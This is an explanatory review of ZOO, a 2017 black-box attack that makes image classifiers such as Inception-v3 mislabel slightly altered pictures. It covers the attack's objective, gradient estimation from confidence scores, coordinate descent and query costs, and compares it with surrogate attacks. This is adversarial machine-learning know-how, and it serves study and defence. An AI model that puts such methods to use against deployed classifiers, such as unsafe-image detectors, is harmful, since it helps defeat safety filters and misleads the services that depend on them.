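# ZOO: The 2017 Zeroth-Order Black-Box Attack on Deep Neural Networks

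## Black-box attacks before ZOO

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimization, is a method for making an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing the picture very slightly. The attacker does not need to know how the classifier works inside. They submit pictures and use the scores it returns to work out which changes push it towards a mistake. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *ZOO*, attackers without inside knowledge usually built an imitation of the classifier and attacked that.

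### Adversarial examples

The classifiers here are deep neural networks, long chains of simple numerical functions whose weights come from training on labelled pictures. A network takes an image as a list of numbers, called coordinates, with one for each colour channel of each pixel. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test set of 28 × 28 greyscale images, has 784 coordinates. A colour photograph at the size that Google's Inception-v3 network takes has 299 × 299 × 3, or 268,203. The network outputs a probability for each possible class, called a confidence score. The scores add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the label.

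An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates its definition with a photograph that a network correctly labels "panda" and an altered copy that looks identical to a person but gets a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change could make deep networks misclassify an input, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers were still trying to explain this weakness in 2026.

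An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "grand piano" for a picture of a bagel. The difference matters most when there are many classes. ImageNet, the photo dataset used to train most of the large classifiers in this literature, has 1,000 classes, so 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack but only one does for a targeted attack.

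Distortion is the size of the change, and it has two common measures. If δᵢ is the change to coordinate i, the L2 distortion is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), and the L-infinity distortion is the largest single |δᵢ|. The two can differ greatly. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, shifting all 268,203 coordinates of a photograph by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distortion of 0.01 but an L2 distortion of about 5.2. Shifting one coordinate by 0.5 gives 0.5 on both. ZOO minimizes L2, so its distortion figures are not directly comparable with those of attacks that cap L-infinity. Chen and colleagues regard the best measure of similarity between two images as an open question.

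### What a white-box attacker can compute

To change a picture efficiently, an attacker wants to know whether raising or lowering each coordinate brings the network closer to a mistake. The attacker defines a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from the desired outcome. The gradient is the list of slopes of that loss, one per coordinate, and the sign of each slope shows whether to raise or lower that coordinate.

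A white-box attacker, who can see the network's weights, computes the gradient by backpropagation, the same procedure used to train networks. Backpropagation works layer by layer from the output to the input, multiplying the local slopes together by the chain rule. One backward pass gives the slopes for all input coordinates. A black-box attacker cannot do this calculation because the local slopes depend on the weights and on the values inside each layer, which are hidden.

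Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed how little an attacker needs beyond this. Their fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes the gradient once, throws away everything but the signs, and moves each coordinate by the same small amount ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss function used to train the network, θ the weights and y the correct label. Increasing J makes the correct label less likely. One of their test networks misclassified 89.4% of the images they made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works. Their own white-box attack, which ZOO adapts, searches for that smallest change using many steps of gradient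 descent.

### Three levels of access

Chen and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can run backpropagation on the target model and whether they can query it, which means submitting an image and reading the output. A white-box attacker can do both. A black-box attacker can query the target but has no access to its internals. In what they call the "no-box" setting, the attacker can do neither and has only ordinary images with their correct labels.

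Other authors use "black-box" more loosely. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) fooled Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, with pictures they had prepared entirely on their own networks, without using any of Clarifai's answers. The ZOO paper cites this as an example of an attack through queries, although by the paper's own scheme it is closer to a no-box attack.

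Many commercial services do allow queries, though they differ in how much they give back. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, described three:

- Clarifai's detector for unsafe images returned a probability for any image sent to it. After the first 2,500 predictions the price started at 2.40 dollars per thousand, so an attack of a million queries would cost about 2,400 dollars.
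- Google Cloud Vision returned scores for a varying number of top classes only, and the scores did not add up to 1.
- Google Photos attached labels with no scores at all.

ZOO assumes the attacker sees a confidence score for every class, which is the most informative of these arrangements. If the model returns scores for only some classes and the target class is not among them, a targeted attack of this kind has no score to increase. An attacker who sees only the predicted label usually learns nothing from a tiny change to the input, because the label stays the same.

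### Attacking an imitation

Before ZOO, the best-known query-based attack needed only the target's labels. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a surrogate model, which they call a "substitute", to imitate the target, and then used white-box methods on the surrogate. The difficulty is choosing which images to query. Querying every possible image is infeasible, and the surrogate failed to learn when they queried images of random noise.

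1. The attacker collects a small seed set of plausible inputs. For digits, 100 to 150 images were enough.
2. The attacker picks an architecture suited to the task, such as a convolutional network for images. The exact choice turned out to matter little.
3. The attacker queries the target with every image in the set and records the labels.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate on these labelled images.
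5. The attacker enlarges the set by Jacobian-based augmentation, explained below, and returns to step 3. Papernot and colleagues ran six such rounds in their main experiment.
6. The attacker makes adversarial examples on the finished surrogate, for instance with the fast gradient sign method, and submits them to the target.

The Jacobian in step 5 is the table of slopes of every output of the surrogate with respect to every input coordinate. For each image x in the set, the attacker takes the row of the table that belongs to the label the target gave, keeps the signs, and adds a new image

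x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[label])

with a step λ of 0.1. The new image lies in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, and there a fresh label from the target is most informative about where one class ends and another begins. Each round doubles the set, so 100 seed images grow to 6,400 after six rounds. To stop the doubling, Papernot and colleagues later augmented only a random sample of fixed size in each round, which cut the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

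Step 6 depends on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, observed it even between models with different architectures and training sets, provided that both do the same task. Digit classifiers that the researchers had trained through the online services of MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84%, 96% and 89% of the images, respectively. A surrogate whose training set started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad was nearly as useful to the attacker as a more accurate one, although it reached only 67% accuracy, which is very poor for MNIST. However, an ε of 0.3 moves each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range, which leaves a digit readable but is clearly visible.

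### Where transfer fails

Papernot and colleagues tested untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, on images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. Liu and colleagues used larger images and also tested targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label. They took five networks trained on ImageNet, made adversarial versions of 100 photographs on one network at a time, and tried them on the other four. The other networks correctly labeled only 5% to 39% of the untargeted examples. Targeted examples almost always got the chosen label from the network used to make them, but only 0% to 4% got it from another network.

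Their plots of the networks' decisions around a single photograph suggest why. The region in which a network labels the photograph correctly is small and has much the same boundary for all five networks, so a change that makes one network mislabel the photograph tends to fool the others too. Farther out, the networks assign different wrong labels. The gradients of different networks were also nearly at right angles to each other, so an attacker of large networks could not rely on a surrogate's gradient to point the right way for the target. On MNIST, by contrast, Papernot and colleagues had found that the signs of the surrogate's and the target's gradients agreed far more often than chance would predict.

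Liu and colleagues improved matters by attacking several networks together. An image made to fool four of them at once got its chosen label from the fifth in 11% to 46% of cases. Against Clarifai, 18% of such images drew a label close to the intended one, by the researchers' own judgement, compared with 2% for images made on a single network. Transfer also cost distortion. The images in these tests differed from the originals by a root-mean-square 23 to 31 units per coordinate on a scale of 0 to 255, while images with a change below 2 units fooled the network they came from but transferred poorly. (The surrogates here were ready-made networks, so the figures measure transfer itself and not the training loop of Papernot and colleagues.)

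Chen and colleagues argue that size is a further obstacle, because a surrogate for Inception-v3 would need comparable capacity and an enormous number of labelled queries. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training one. The surrogate method also has two advantages over ZOO. It needs only labels from the target model, and once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can make any number of adversarial examples without further queries, whereas ZOO needs new queries for every image.

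### Queries without a surrogate

Before ZOO, Weilin Xu and colleagues had already attacked malware detectors without using a surrogate model. They evolved malware with a genetic algorithm, keeping the variants to which the detector gave favourable scores. Papernot and colleagues called the attack inefficient because it took six days to find 500 evading files. They also reported that Xu's team had concluded it needed too many queries to work against remote targets.

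*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) presented black-box attacks on deep image classifiers eight months before ZOO. Its main attack is a greedy local search. The search starts with a random tenth of the pixels, strongly changes each one in turn, and queries the network to measure the effect on the correct class's score. It then makes a lasting change to the five pixels that lower the score most, keeping their brightness within the valid range. If the network still gives the correct label, the next round tests the pixels in small squares around those five. The search stops after 150 rounds if it has not succeeded. On a 224 × 224 image, these settings allow about 5,000 queries in the first round and at most 500 in each later one, for a maximum of roughly 80,000.

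Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's attack already ran on ImageNet networks. It raised the error rate of one VGG network, a common design of the time, from 58% to 94%, and of a deeper one from 46% to 72%, while changing only about half a percent of the pixels in each image. The attack was untargeted, although Ilyas and colleagues at one point describe it otherwise. Its search only pushes the correct class down and does not control which class replaces it. They described each round as computing "an implicit approximation to the gradient". Chen and colleagues do not cite this work and present earlier query attacks as ones that train surrogates, so someone who reads only their paper could easily be wrong about which method came first.

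Chen and colleagues added an explicit estimate of the gradient and combined it with a strong white-box objective. Greedy search ranks pixels by their effect on one score, whereas ZOO estimates a slope for each coordinate it tries from the network's outputs at two nearby points. It then uses these slopes to optimize a version of the Carlini-Wagner objective, which weighs distortion against progress towards a wrong class, including one the attacker chooses. Chen and colleagues also found ways to make this practical on a network as large as Inception-v3. Query-only attacks had reached ImageNet before, so ZOO's claim to novelty at that scale rests on this combination.

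The paper appeared as a preprint in August 2017 and then at AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security held in Dallas on 3 November 2017 alongside CCS, a large computer-security conference. The AISec (2017) call for papers listed adversarial learning first among its topics. In the proceedings, as listed in dblp's *10th AISec@CCS 2017* (2017), ZOO comes directly after a paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. They used the white-box attack that Chen and colleagues had set out to run without access to the gradient.

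## How ZOO builds an adversarial image, step by step

ZOO starts with a correctly labelled picture and makes small changes to some of its coordinates in each of hundreds or thousands of rounds. It guides these changes with the Carlini-Wagner attack's objective, with one modification that lets an attacker compute it from confidence scores alone.

### The objective

The attack looks for the image x that minimizes

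‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x, t)

Here x₀ is the original image, t is the target class and ‖x − x₀‖² is the squared L2 distortion. The loss f is positive until the network gives the target class the highest score. The constant c sets how much distortion the attacker accepts to lower the loss.

Carlini and Wagner compute f from the logits, Z. These are the raw numbers, one per class, that the network produces just before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

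F(x)ₖ = exp(Zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

Their loss takes the largest logit among the other classes and subtracts the target's:

f(x, t) = max{ maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ }

With κ = 0, the default in ZOO, the loss reaches its minimum of 0 as soon as the target class's score equals the highest score among the other classes. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's score is higher by a margin, which helps when the attacker wants the image to transfer to another model.

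A black-box attacker cannot see logits, so Chen and colleagues use the logarithms of the confidence scores:

f(x, t) = max{ maxᵢ≠ₜ log F(x)ᵢ − log F(x)ₜ, −κ }

For an untargeted attack, the loss is the log score of the original class minus the highest log score among the other classes, with the same floor.

For a softmax network, this loss equals the old one, although Chen and colleagues present it as a new loss inspired by the old one. The logarithm of a softmax score is log Fᵢ = Zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ). The sum is the same for every class, so subtracting one log score from another cancels it. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), a paper on copying models through queries, notes the same cancellation. The attacker therefore loses nothing by not seeing the logits, provided the service reports its scores precisely enough.

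One of the ZOO paper's test pictures shows why the logarithm matters. Inception-v3 labels it "bagel" with 97.0% confidence and gives the attacker's target, "grand piano", only 0.0006%. Suppose a small change to the picture doubles the piano's probability and leaves the bagel's unchanged. The difference between the plain probabilities shrinks by 0.000006, whereas the log loss falls by 0.69, from about 11.99 to 11.30. With c = 10, the value used for this picture, the weighted loss without the logarithm would fall by only 0.00006, less than the 0.0001 that the distortion term adds when a single coordinate moves by 0.01.

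Carlini and Wagner had already compared such losses in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. On MNIST, with the same method of keeping pixels in range, the logit version always succeeded, while the version with plain probabilities succeeded in 44% of cases on average and in 18% for the hardest target classes. They traced the failure of related losses to slopes that are tiny near the original picture and about half a million times larger near the adversarial one, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large for the search to finish well.

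The log loss can still fail if the service rounds its scores. Rounded to four decimal places, the piano's score would be 0.0000, its logarithm would be minus infinity, and the attacker couldn't tell which changes helped.

Carlini and Wagner found that values of c below 0.1 rarely worked on MNIST, while values above 1 always worked but gave more distortion, so they recommend the smallest c that succeeds. For small images, Chen and colleagues search for this value by running the attack up to nine times, starting from c = 0.01. For Inception-v3, they fix c at 10 because each repetition takes too many queries.

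### Estimating slopes from scores

The distortion term needs no queries, because the attacker has both images. For f, ZOO estimates each slope with a finite difference:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

The symbol eᵢ stands for a change to coordinate i only. The attacker raises that coordinate by h in one copy of the image, lowers it by h in another, and queries the network with both. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 in all their experiments.

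Comparing one altered copy with the current image would take about half as many queries. The symmetric version is more accurate, as a Taylor expansion of a smooth function shows:

f(x ± h) = f(x) ± h·f′(x) + (h²/2)·f″(x) ± (h³/6)·f‴(x) + …

Subtracting the two values cancels the terms in f and f″. Dividing by 2h then gives f′ with an error of about (h²/6)·f‴, which is of order h², while the one-sided estimate has an error of order h.

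The same two queries also give an estimate of the curvature, or second derivative:

ĥᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·eᵢ)] / h²

The only extra value needed is f(x), the loss at the current image. It does not depend on i, so one additional query is enough for all coordinates.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which can make the estimates inaccurate when h is very small, even though a smaller h is always better by the Taylor argument. Near 12, where the bagel's loss starts, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about one millionth apart. If each value of f is off by that much, the slope estimate can be off by 0.01 and the curvature estimate by 400, because the curvature formula divides by h², or 0.00000001. *Prior Convictions* (2018), a later paper on black-box attacks, accordingly describes the step size as something to tune in practice. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021),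 however, found in *Output Randomization* that increasing h sharply reduced ZOO's success on an ordinary MNIST network.

Chen and colleagues argue that rough slopes are good enough, since the fast gradient sign method works with nothing but signs. An estimate of zero, however, has no useful sign, and on MNIST they ran into exactly this problem. It came from the way Carlini and Wagner keep brightness values between 0 and 1. They write each coordinate as

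xᵢ = (1 + tanh wᵢ) / 2

and search over w, which can take any value. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the picture stays valid automatically. But the slope of x with respect to w is 2x(1 − x), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and only about 0.002 for a nearly black one with x = 0.001. A probe of 0.0001 in w then moves that pixel by 0.0000002, and the effect on the scores can disappear in rounding error.

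Most pixels in an MNIST digit are close to pure black or white, where tanh made many gradient estimates vanish. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped tanh for MNIST and used clipping, which moves any out-of-range pixel back to the nearest limit after each update. They kept tanh for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs, because few of those pixels are near the limits and the search converged faster with it. Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping can work poorly with update rules that carry information from one step to the next, as ADAM does.

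### Updating 128 coordinates at a time

Ordinary gradient descent needs the slope along every coordinate before each step. Inception-v3 has 268,203 input coordinates, and estimating each slope takes two queries, so one step requires 536,406 queries. According to Chen and colleagues, one evaluation takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. Even at 10 milliseconds each, one step would take about an hour and a half if the queries ran one after another, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) probes document images along random directions instead of one coordinate at a time for the same reason.

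ZOO's remedy is stochastic coordinate descent, which updates a few randomly chosen coordinates at a time. It can work on a single coordinate using two queries, but Chen and colleagues update 128 per round because a graphics processor handles images most efficiently in batches. A round therefore takes 256 queries, plus one if the attacker also estimates curvatures. The attacker makes all 128 estimates from the same current image, then changes all 128 coordinates together.

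The slope alone does not determine how far to move. Chen and colleagues tried two rules for this.

**ZOO-ADAM** adapts ADAM, a standard method for training networks. For every coordinate it keeps a running average of past slopes, Mᵢ, and of their squares, vᵢ:

Mᵢ ← 0.9·Mᵢ + 0.1·ĝᵢ

vᵢ ← 0.999·vᵢ + 0.001·ĝᵢ²

Both start at zero, which makes them too small at first. The method corrects for this by dividing them by 1 − 0.9ᵀ and 1 − 0.999ᵀ, where T is the number of updates that this coordinate has had. If M̂ᵢ and v̂ᵢ are the corrected values, the coordinate moves by

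δ = −η · M̂ᵢ / √v̂ᵢ

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The step size η is 0.01 for the small images and 0.002 for Inception-v3. On a coordinate's first update the fraction is 1 or −1, so the coordinate moves by exactly η, however steep or shallow the slope. Later moves shrink if the estimates keep changing sign. This suits an attack whose slopes have a fairly reliable direction but an unreliable size.

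**ZOO-Newton** uses the curvature. Three values of f along one coordinate define a parabola, and the distance to its lowest point is the slope divided by the curvature. The rule moves part of that distance:

δ = −η · ĝᵢ / ĥᵢ if ĥᵢ > 0, and δ = −η · ĝᵢ otherwise

If the curvature is zero or negative, the parabola has no lowest point, so the rule simply follows the slope downhill.

Chen and colleagues preferred ADAM to Newton's method because it was usually faster and produced less distortion. ADAM also clearly beat plain gradient descent. Newton's method probably did worse on MNIST because the test network computes its logits from piecewise-linear operations, though they do not give this reason. Between the kinks, f has no curvature of its own, and almost all the true curvature comes from the distortion term, whose curvature is always 2. Newton's rule would then amount to gradient descent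 with half the step size.

Chen and colleagues say on their code page that ADAM usually works better than Newton with well-tuned settings, but that Newton is more stable close to the optimum. When Park and colleagues added random noise to the scores of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and let the attacker average several queries per probe, ZOO-Newton succeeded but ZOO-ADAM did not. They suspect that ZOO-ADAM failed because it distorted the images less.

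### Shrinking the search for large images

Even at 128 coordinates a round, ZOO would need about 2,100 rounds to visit each coordinate of an Inception-v3 image once. Chen and colleagues therefore search a smaller attack space, meaning a smaller set of numbers that the attack may change. For instance, the attacker optimizes a coarse grid y of 32 × 32 × 3 values, scales it up to 299 × 299 × 3 by bilinear interpolation, and adds the result D(y) to the original:

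x = x₀ + D(y)

Interpolation computes each pixel's change as a weighted average of the nearest grid values. The picture keeps its full resolution, and only the perturbation is coarse. Neighbouring grid points are about nine pixels apart, so one probe now changes a patch of pixels. The objective still measures distortion on the full-size perturbation.

| Attack space | Coordinates | Queries for a full gradient | Rounds of 128 to cover it once |
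|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 24 |
| 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 96 |
| 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 | 98,304 | 384 |
| 299 × 299 × 3 | 268,203 | 536,406 | about 2,100 |

A coarse grid can only produce smooth, blotchy changes, and there may be no adversarial example among them. In the smallest space, for example, ZOO could not get any wrong label for the bagel picture, including "grand piano". When this happens, the objective levels off while f is still above zero, but too small a c could have the same effect.

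The **hierarchical attack** starts with a small search space and enlarges it when progress slows. The attacker scales the current grid up to the next size, so the perturbation found so far becomes the starting point for a finer search. For the bagel, Chen and colleagues moved to 64 × 64 × 3 at round 2,000 of 20,000 and to 128 × 128 × 3 at round 10,000. The attack failed when they left this technique out.

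The larger spaces contain many coordinates that hardly matter, such as those in the corners of a photograph. **Importance sampling** makes ZOO choose promising coordinates more often:

1. Divide the current perturbation into 8 × 8 regions, separately for each colour channel.
2. Find the largest absolute change in each region.
3. Scale this small map up to the size of the new attack space.
4. Divide by the total, so that the values add up to 1, and use them as the probabilities of picking each coordinate.

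The attacker recalculates the map as the perturbation changes. In the bagel attack, the first map came from the perturbation left by the failed 32 × 32 × 3 stage, and it favoured certain parts of the picture and especially the red channel. Chen and colleagues do not use importance sampling in the smallest space, because they want to search all of it. Importance sampling could reinforce early mistakes, since a region that has barely changed gets few further chances to change. They did not report this problem, and in the bagel attack the first success came about 2,200 rounds sooner with importance sampling.

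### Resetting ADAM after the first success

Once the target class has the highest score, f is at its minimum and the attacker only needs to reduce distortion without losing the label. With ADAM, the distortion did not fall as it should. Chen and colleagues noticed that the updates kept raising the target's probability and lowering the original class's even after the attack had succeeded. They attribute this to ADAM's running averages, M and v, which still contain slopes from when the attack was pushing towards the target.

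Coordinate descent makes this worse than it would be in ordinary training. In the 128 × 128 × 3 space, uniform sampling would visit each coordinate only about once every 384 rounds. After one new visit, 90% of M still comes from older slopes. The bagel attack first succeeded at round 15,227. The remaining rounds allowed about 12 more visits per coordinate on average, after which the old slopes would still have 28% of their original weight. Old values fade far more slowly from v, the average of squared slopes.

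To fix this, ZOO resets M, v and the update counts to zero when f first reaches its floor. It keeps the perturbation, but later updates depend only on new slopes. The reset gave a slightly smaller final distortion for the bagel.

### Probes smaller than one grey level

An 8-bit image file stores each coordinate as one of 256 levels, spaced 1/255 or about 0.0039 apart. ZOO's h of 0.0001 is about 1/39 of that spacing. Such a small step caused no trouble in the original experiments because, as *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) points out, the attack passed real-valued images directly to the network. If a service accepts only 8-bit files, rounding could erase the probe.

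Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of rounding, so this account is inferred from the numbers. If the original picture comes from an 8-bit file, every coordinate starts exactly on a level. Raising or lowering one by 0.0001 and saving the file gives back the original picture, so the two queries return the same scores, the estimated slope is zero and the attack never starts. If the coordinates instead lay at random points between levels, about one probe in 20 would cross a rounding boundary. The two files would then differ by a whole level, and the formula would overstate the slope about twentyfold. *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019) supports the general point that rounding hinders ZOO. It counts ZOO among the attacks that rely on real-valued changes and calls integer-only input an intrinsic form of defence.

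The attacker could raise h to a full level, but the h-squared error would then grow about 1,500-fold. Park and colleagues' result on MNIST also suggests that larger probes can make ZOO succeed much less often.

Rounding also damages the finished image. Bu and colleagues ran ZOO against Inception-v3 on 100 ImageNet pictures, then rounded the results to whole grey levels. The success rate fell from 89% to 5% for untargeted attacks and from 69% to 5% for targeted ones. Raising κ to make the examples more robust did not help. Their distortion figures imply that the untargeted images typically changed by only about one grey level per coordinate, so rounding altered a substantial part of the perturbation. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate at its default settings also fell, from 100% to 10%, so this part of the problem comes from seeking the smallest possible change and not from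 estimating gradients.

In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), three of whom had also co-written the ZOO paper, tested ZOO on ImageNet against two defences that coarsen the input before it reaches the network. ZOO succeeded in 8% of cases against bit-depth reduction, which leaves fewer brightness levels, and in 0% against JPEG compression at quality 75. For comparison, it succeeded in only 18% of their targeted tests on the undefended network.

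Alzantot and colleagues attribute the failures to the defences being non-differentiable. ZOO never differentiates the network, but rounding makes the scores change in steps, and two points on the same step give an estimated slope of zero. That explanation fits both results, but they did not vary the probe size h, so the experiment does not show how much of the failure came from it.

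## ZOO's results and their cost in queries

Chen and colleagues tested ZOO on undefended networks on their own machines, so the small pixel changes it uses as probes weren't lost to rounding in an image file format. They mainly compared it with the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses exact gradients. The gap between the two attacks therefore shows roughly how much an attacker loses by estimating the gradients.

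### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues attacked the two small networks that Carlini and Wagner had used. Alzantot and colleagues, who later attacked the same networks, report accuracies of 99.5% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues ran 200 untargeted attacks on randomly chosen test images. They also ran 900 targeted attacks, trying to get each of 100 images classified as each of the nine other classes.

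For each value of c, ZOO ran for up to 3,000 iterations on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. The white-box attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations on both, but each of its iterations updates every coordinate. A run ended early if the loss had not fallen for 100 iterations. The table below gives the success rate, mean L2 distortion and mean time per attack.

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
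|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner (white-box) | 100%; 1.48; 0.48 min | 100%; 2.01; 0.53 min | 100%; 0.18; 0.20 min | 100%; 0.38; 0.16 min |
| ZOO-ADAM | 100%; 1.50; 1.38 min | 98.9%; 1.99; 1.62 min | 100%; 0.20; 3.43 min | 96.8%; 0.40; 3.95 min |
| Surrogate, fast gradient sign | 40.6%; no L2 given; 0.002 s | 7.48%; no L2 given; 0.002 s | 76.1%; no L2 given; 0.005 s | 11.48%; no L2 given; 0.005 s |
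| Surrogate, Carlini-Wagner | 33.3%; 3.61; 0.76 min | 26.74%; 5.27; 0.80 min | 25.3%; 2.97; 0.47 min | 5.3%; 5.74; 0.49 min |

Training the surrogate took a further 6.16 minutes for MNIST and 7.81 for CIFAR-10, once for all images.

Estimating slopes makes the attack only slightly less effective on these networks. ZOO-ADAM's mean distortion was at most 11% above the white-box attack's. On targeted MNIST it was slightly lower, perhaps because ZOO failed about ten times and the mean leaves out those difficult cases. ZOO-Newton succeeded about as often (97.0% on targeted CIFAR-10), but its distortion there was 36% higher than ZOO-ADAM's. The main drawback was running time. ZOO-ADAM took about three times as long as the white-box attack on MNIST and 17 to 25 times as long on CIFAR-10.

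### How strong was the surrogate baseline?

ZOO beat the surrogate attacks by a wide margin, but the comparison was uneven. Chen and colleagues gave the surrogate one advantage by using the target's architecture for it, which a real attacker would have to guess.

The surrogate was at a disadvantage in other ways. Chen and colleagues trained it from 150 seed images with five rounds of augmentation. If the set doubles each time, as in the original procedure of Papernot and colleagues, it ends at 4,800 images, which takes about as many queries in total. ZOO uses that many in 19 rounds on a single image. The table therefore compares an attack that uses very few queries with one that uses very many, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether a surrogate with more queries would have done better.

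Chen and colleagues' surrogate also did worse than the published one. Papernot and colleagues had fooled MetaMind's digit classifier with 84% of their images at an ε of 0.3, while Chen and colleagues reached only 40.6% on MNIST despite a larger ε of 0.4. The reason is unclear because the target networks were different and Chen and colleagues do not report their surrogate's accuracy.

The surrogate's best result, 76.1% on untargeted CIFAR-10, also involved very large changes to the images. Before clipping, an ε of 0.4 gives an L2 distortion of about 22 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than a hundred times ZOO's.

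For targeted attacks, ZOO's advantage is probably real, because a better surrogate might not have helped much. Liu and colleagues used fully trained ImageNet networks as surrogates, and their targeted examples still rarely transferred unless each was made to fool several networks at once.

### Untargeted attacks on Inception-v3

For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues selected 150 photographs of at least 299 × 299 pixels. They gave ZOO 1,500 rounds per photograph, about 20 minutes, and kept the search in the 32 × 32 × 3 attack space. ZOO succeeded in 88.9% of cases with a mean L2 distortion of 1.20. The white-box attack succeeded every time with 0.37. (No whole number of successes out of 150 gives 88.9%, so the rate probably covers only the photographs left after they skipped those that Inception-v3 already mislabelled.)

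ZOO's distortion was about three times the white-box attack's, a much wider gap than on the small images. The coarse grid, the short run and the fixed c of 10 could all have contributed. Chen and colleagues expected more rounds to improve both the success rate and the distortion. Even so, the changes were tiny. An L2 distortion of 1.20 spread evenly over 268,203 coordinates changes each one by about 0.6 of a grey level.

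Chen and colleagues did not test a surrogate attack on ImageNet, although an attacker could have downloaded a trained network to use as the surrogate. In Liu and colleagues' tests, untargeted images made on such networks fooled other networks in 61% to 95% of cases, without querying the target. ZOO's 88.9% success rate is within that range, but ZOO distorted the images much less, by about 0.6 of a grey level per coordinate compared with about 23. The two sets of results are only roughly comparable because Liu and colleagues did not attack Inception-v3, but a surrogate attack was still the obvious baseline to include.

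### One targeted attack on a large network

The paper's only evidence for targeted attacks on ImageNet is one photograph of a bagel. Chen and colleagues chose it because their untargeted attack had failed on it, and they made the task harder by choosing "grand piano" as the target. One success shows that such an attack is possible, but it isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Ilyas and colleagues, summarizing the paper a year later, credit it only with untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

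Chen and colleagues used the same picture to test what each aid contributed, leaving out one at a time:

| Version of ZOO-ADAM | First success (round) | Final L2 distortion | Final objective |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All aids | 15,227 | 3.43 | 11.7 |
| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.63 | 13.2 |
| No ADAM reset | 15,227 | 3.48 | 12.1 |
| No hierarchical scheme | none in 20,000 | not given | 62.4 |

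The objective started at about 120, which is c = 10 times the bagel image's initial loss of 11.99. Without the hierarchical scheme, the search had reduced the objective only about halfway to zero when it ran out of rounds. The hierarchical scheme was the only aid that determined whether the attack succeeded.

Importance sampling saved about 557,000 queries, and the reset reduced the final distortion by less than 2%. These results come from one image, apparently with one run per version. ZOO picks coordinates at random, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

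Inception-v3 classified the successful image as a piano with very low confidence. The bagel's score fell to about 0.6%, and the piano's rose to just over 0.6%, which was enough for first place. The other 98% or so must have been spread over more than a hundred other classes. With κ = 0, the objective only requires the target class to score highest. A service that rejects low-confidence answers would have discarded the result. A larger κ would require the piano to win by a wider margin, but it would also increase distortion and probably the number of queries. Chen and colleagues did not try this on ImageNet.

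### From rounds to queries

Chen and colleagues report rounds and minutes, but not queries. They point out that 1,500 rounds estimate only 192,000 slopes, fewer than the photograph has coordinates. Each slope takes two queries, so the attack may use up to 384,000 queries, or 256 per round. The budgets below use the same conversion. The commands in IBM's *ZOO-Attack*, the paper's code repository, set the same nine searches over c on the small images and the same limits of 1,500 and 20,000 rounds on ImageNet.

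The last column estimates the cost of each attack at $2.40 per thousand queries, the Clarifai price that Ilyas and colleagues quote. The estimates are rough because nobody ran these attacks on Clarifai.

| Attack on one image | Rounds | Queries | Price (dollars) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, nine values of c | 27,000 | 6,912,000 | 16,600 |
| CIFAR-10, nine values of c | 9,000 | 2,304,000 | 5,500 |
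| Inception-v3, untargeted | 1,500 | 384,000 | 920 |
| Inception-v3, bagel to first success | 15,227 | 3,898,112 | 9,300 |
| Inception-v3, bagel, full run | 20,000 | 5,120,000 | 12,300 |

The query counts in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows are upper limits, because stalled runs end early. They are so high because ZOO repeats the attack for each value of c and keeps reducing the distortion after it succeeds. An attacker who accepts the first image that works needs far fewer queries.

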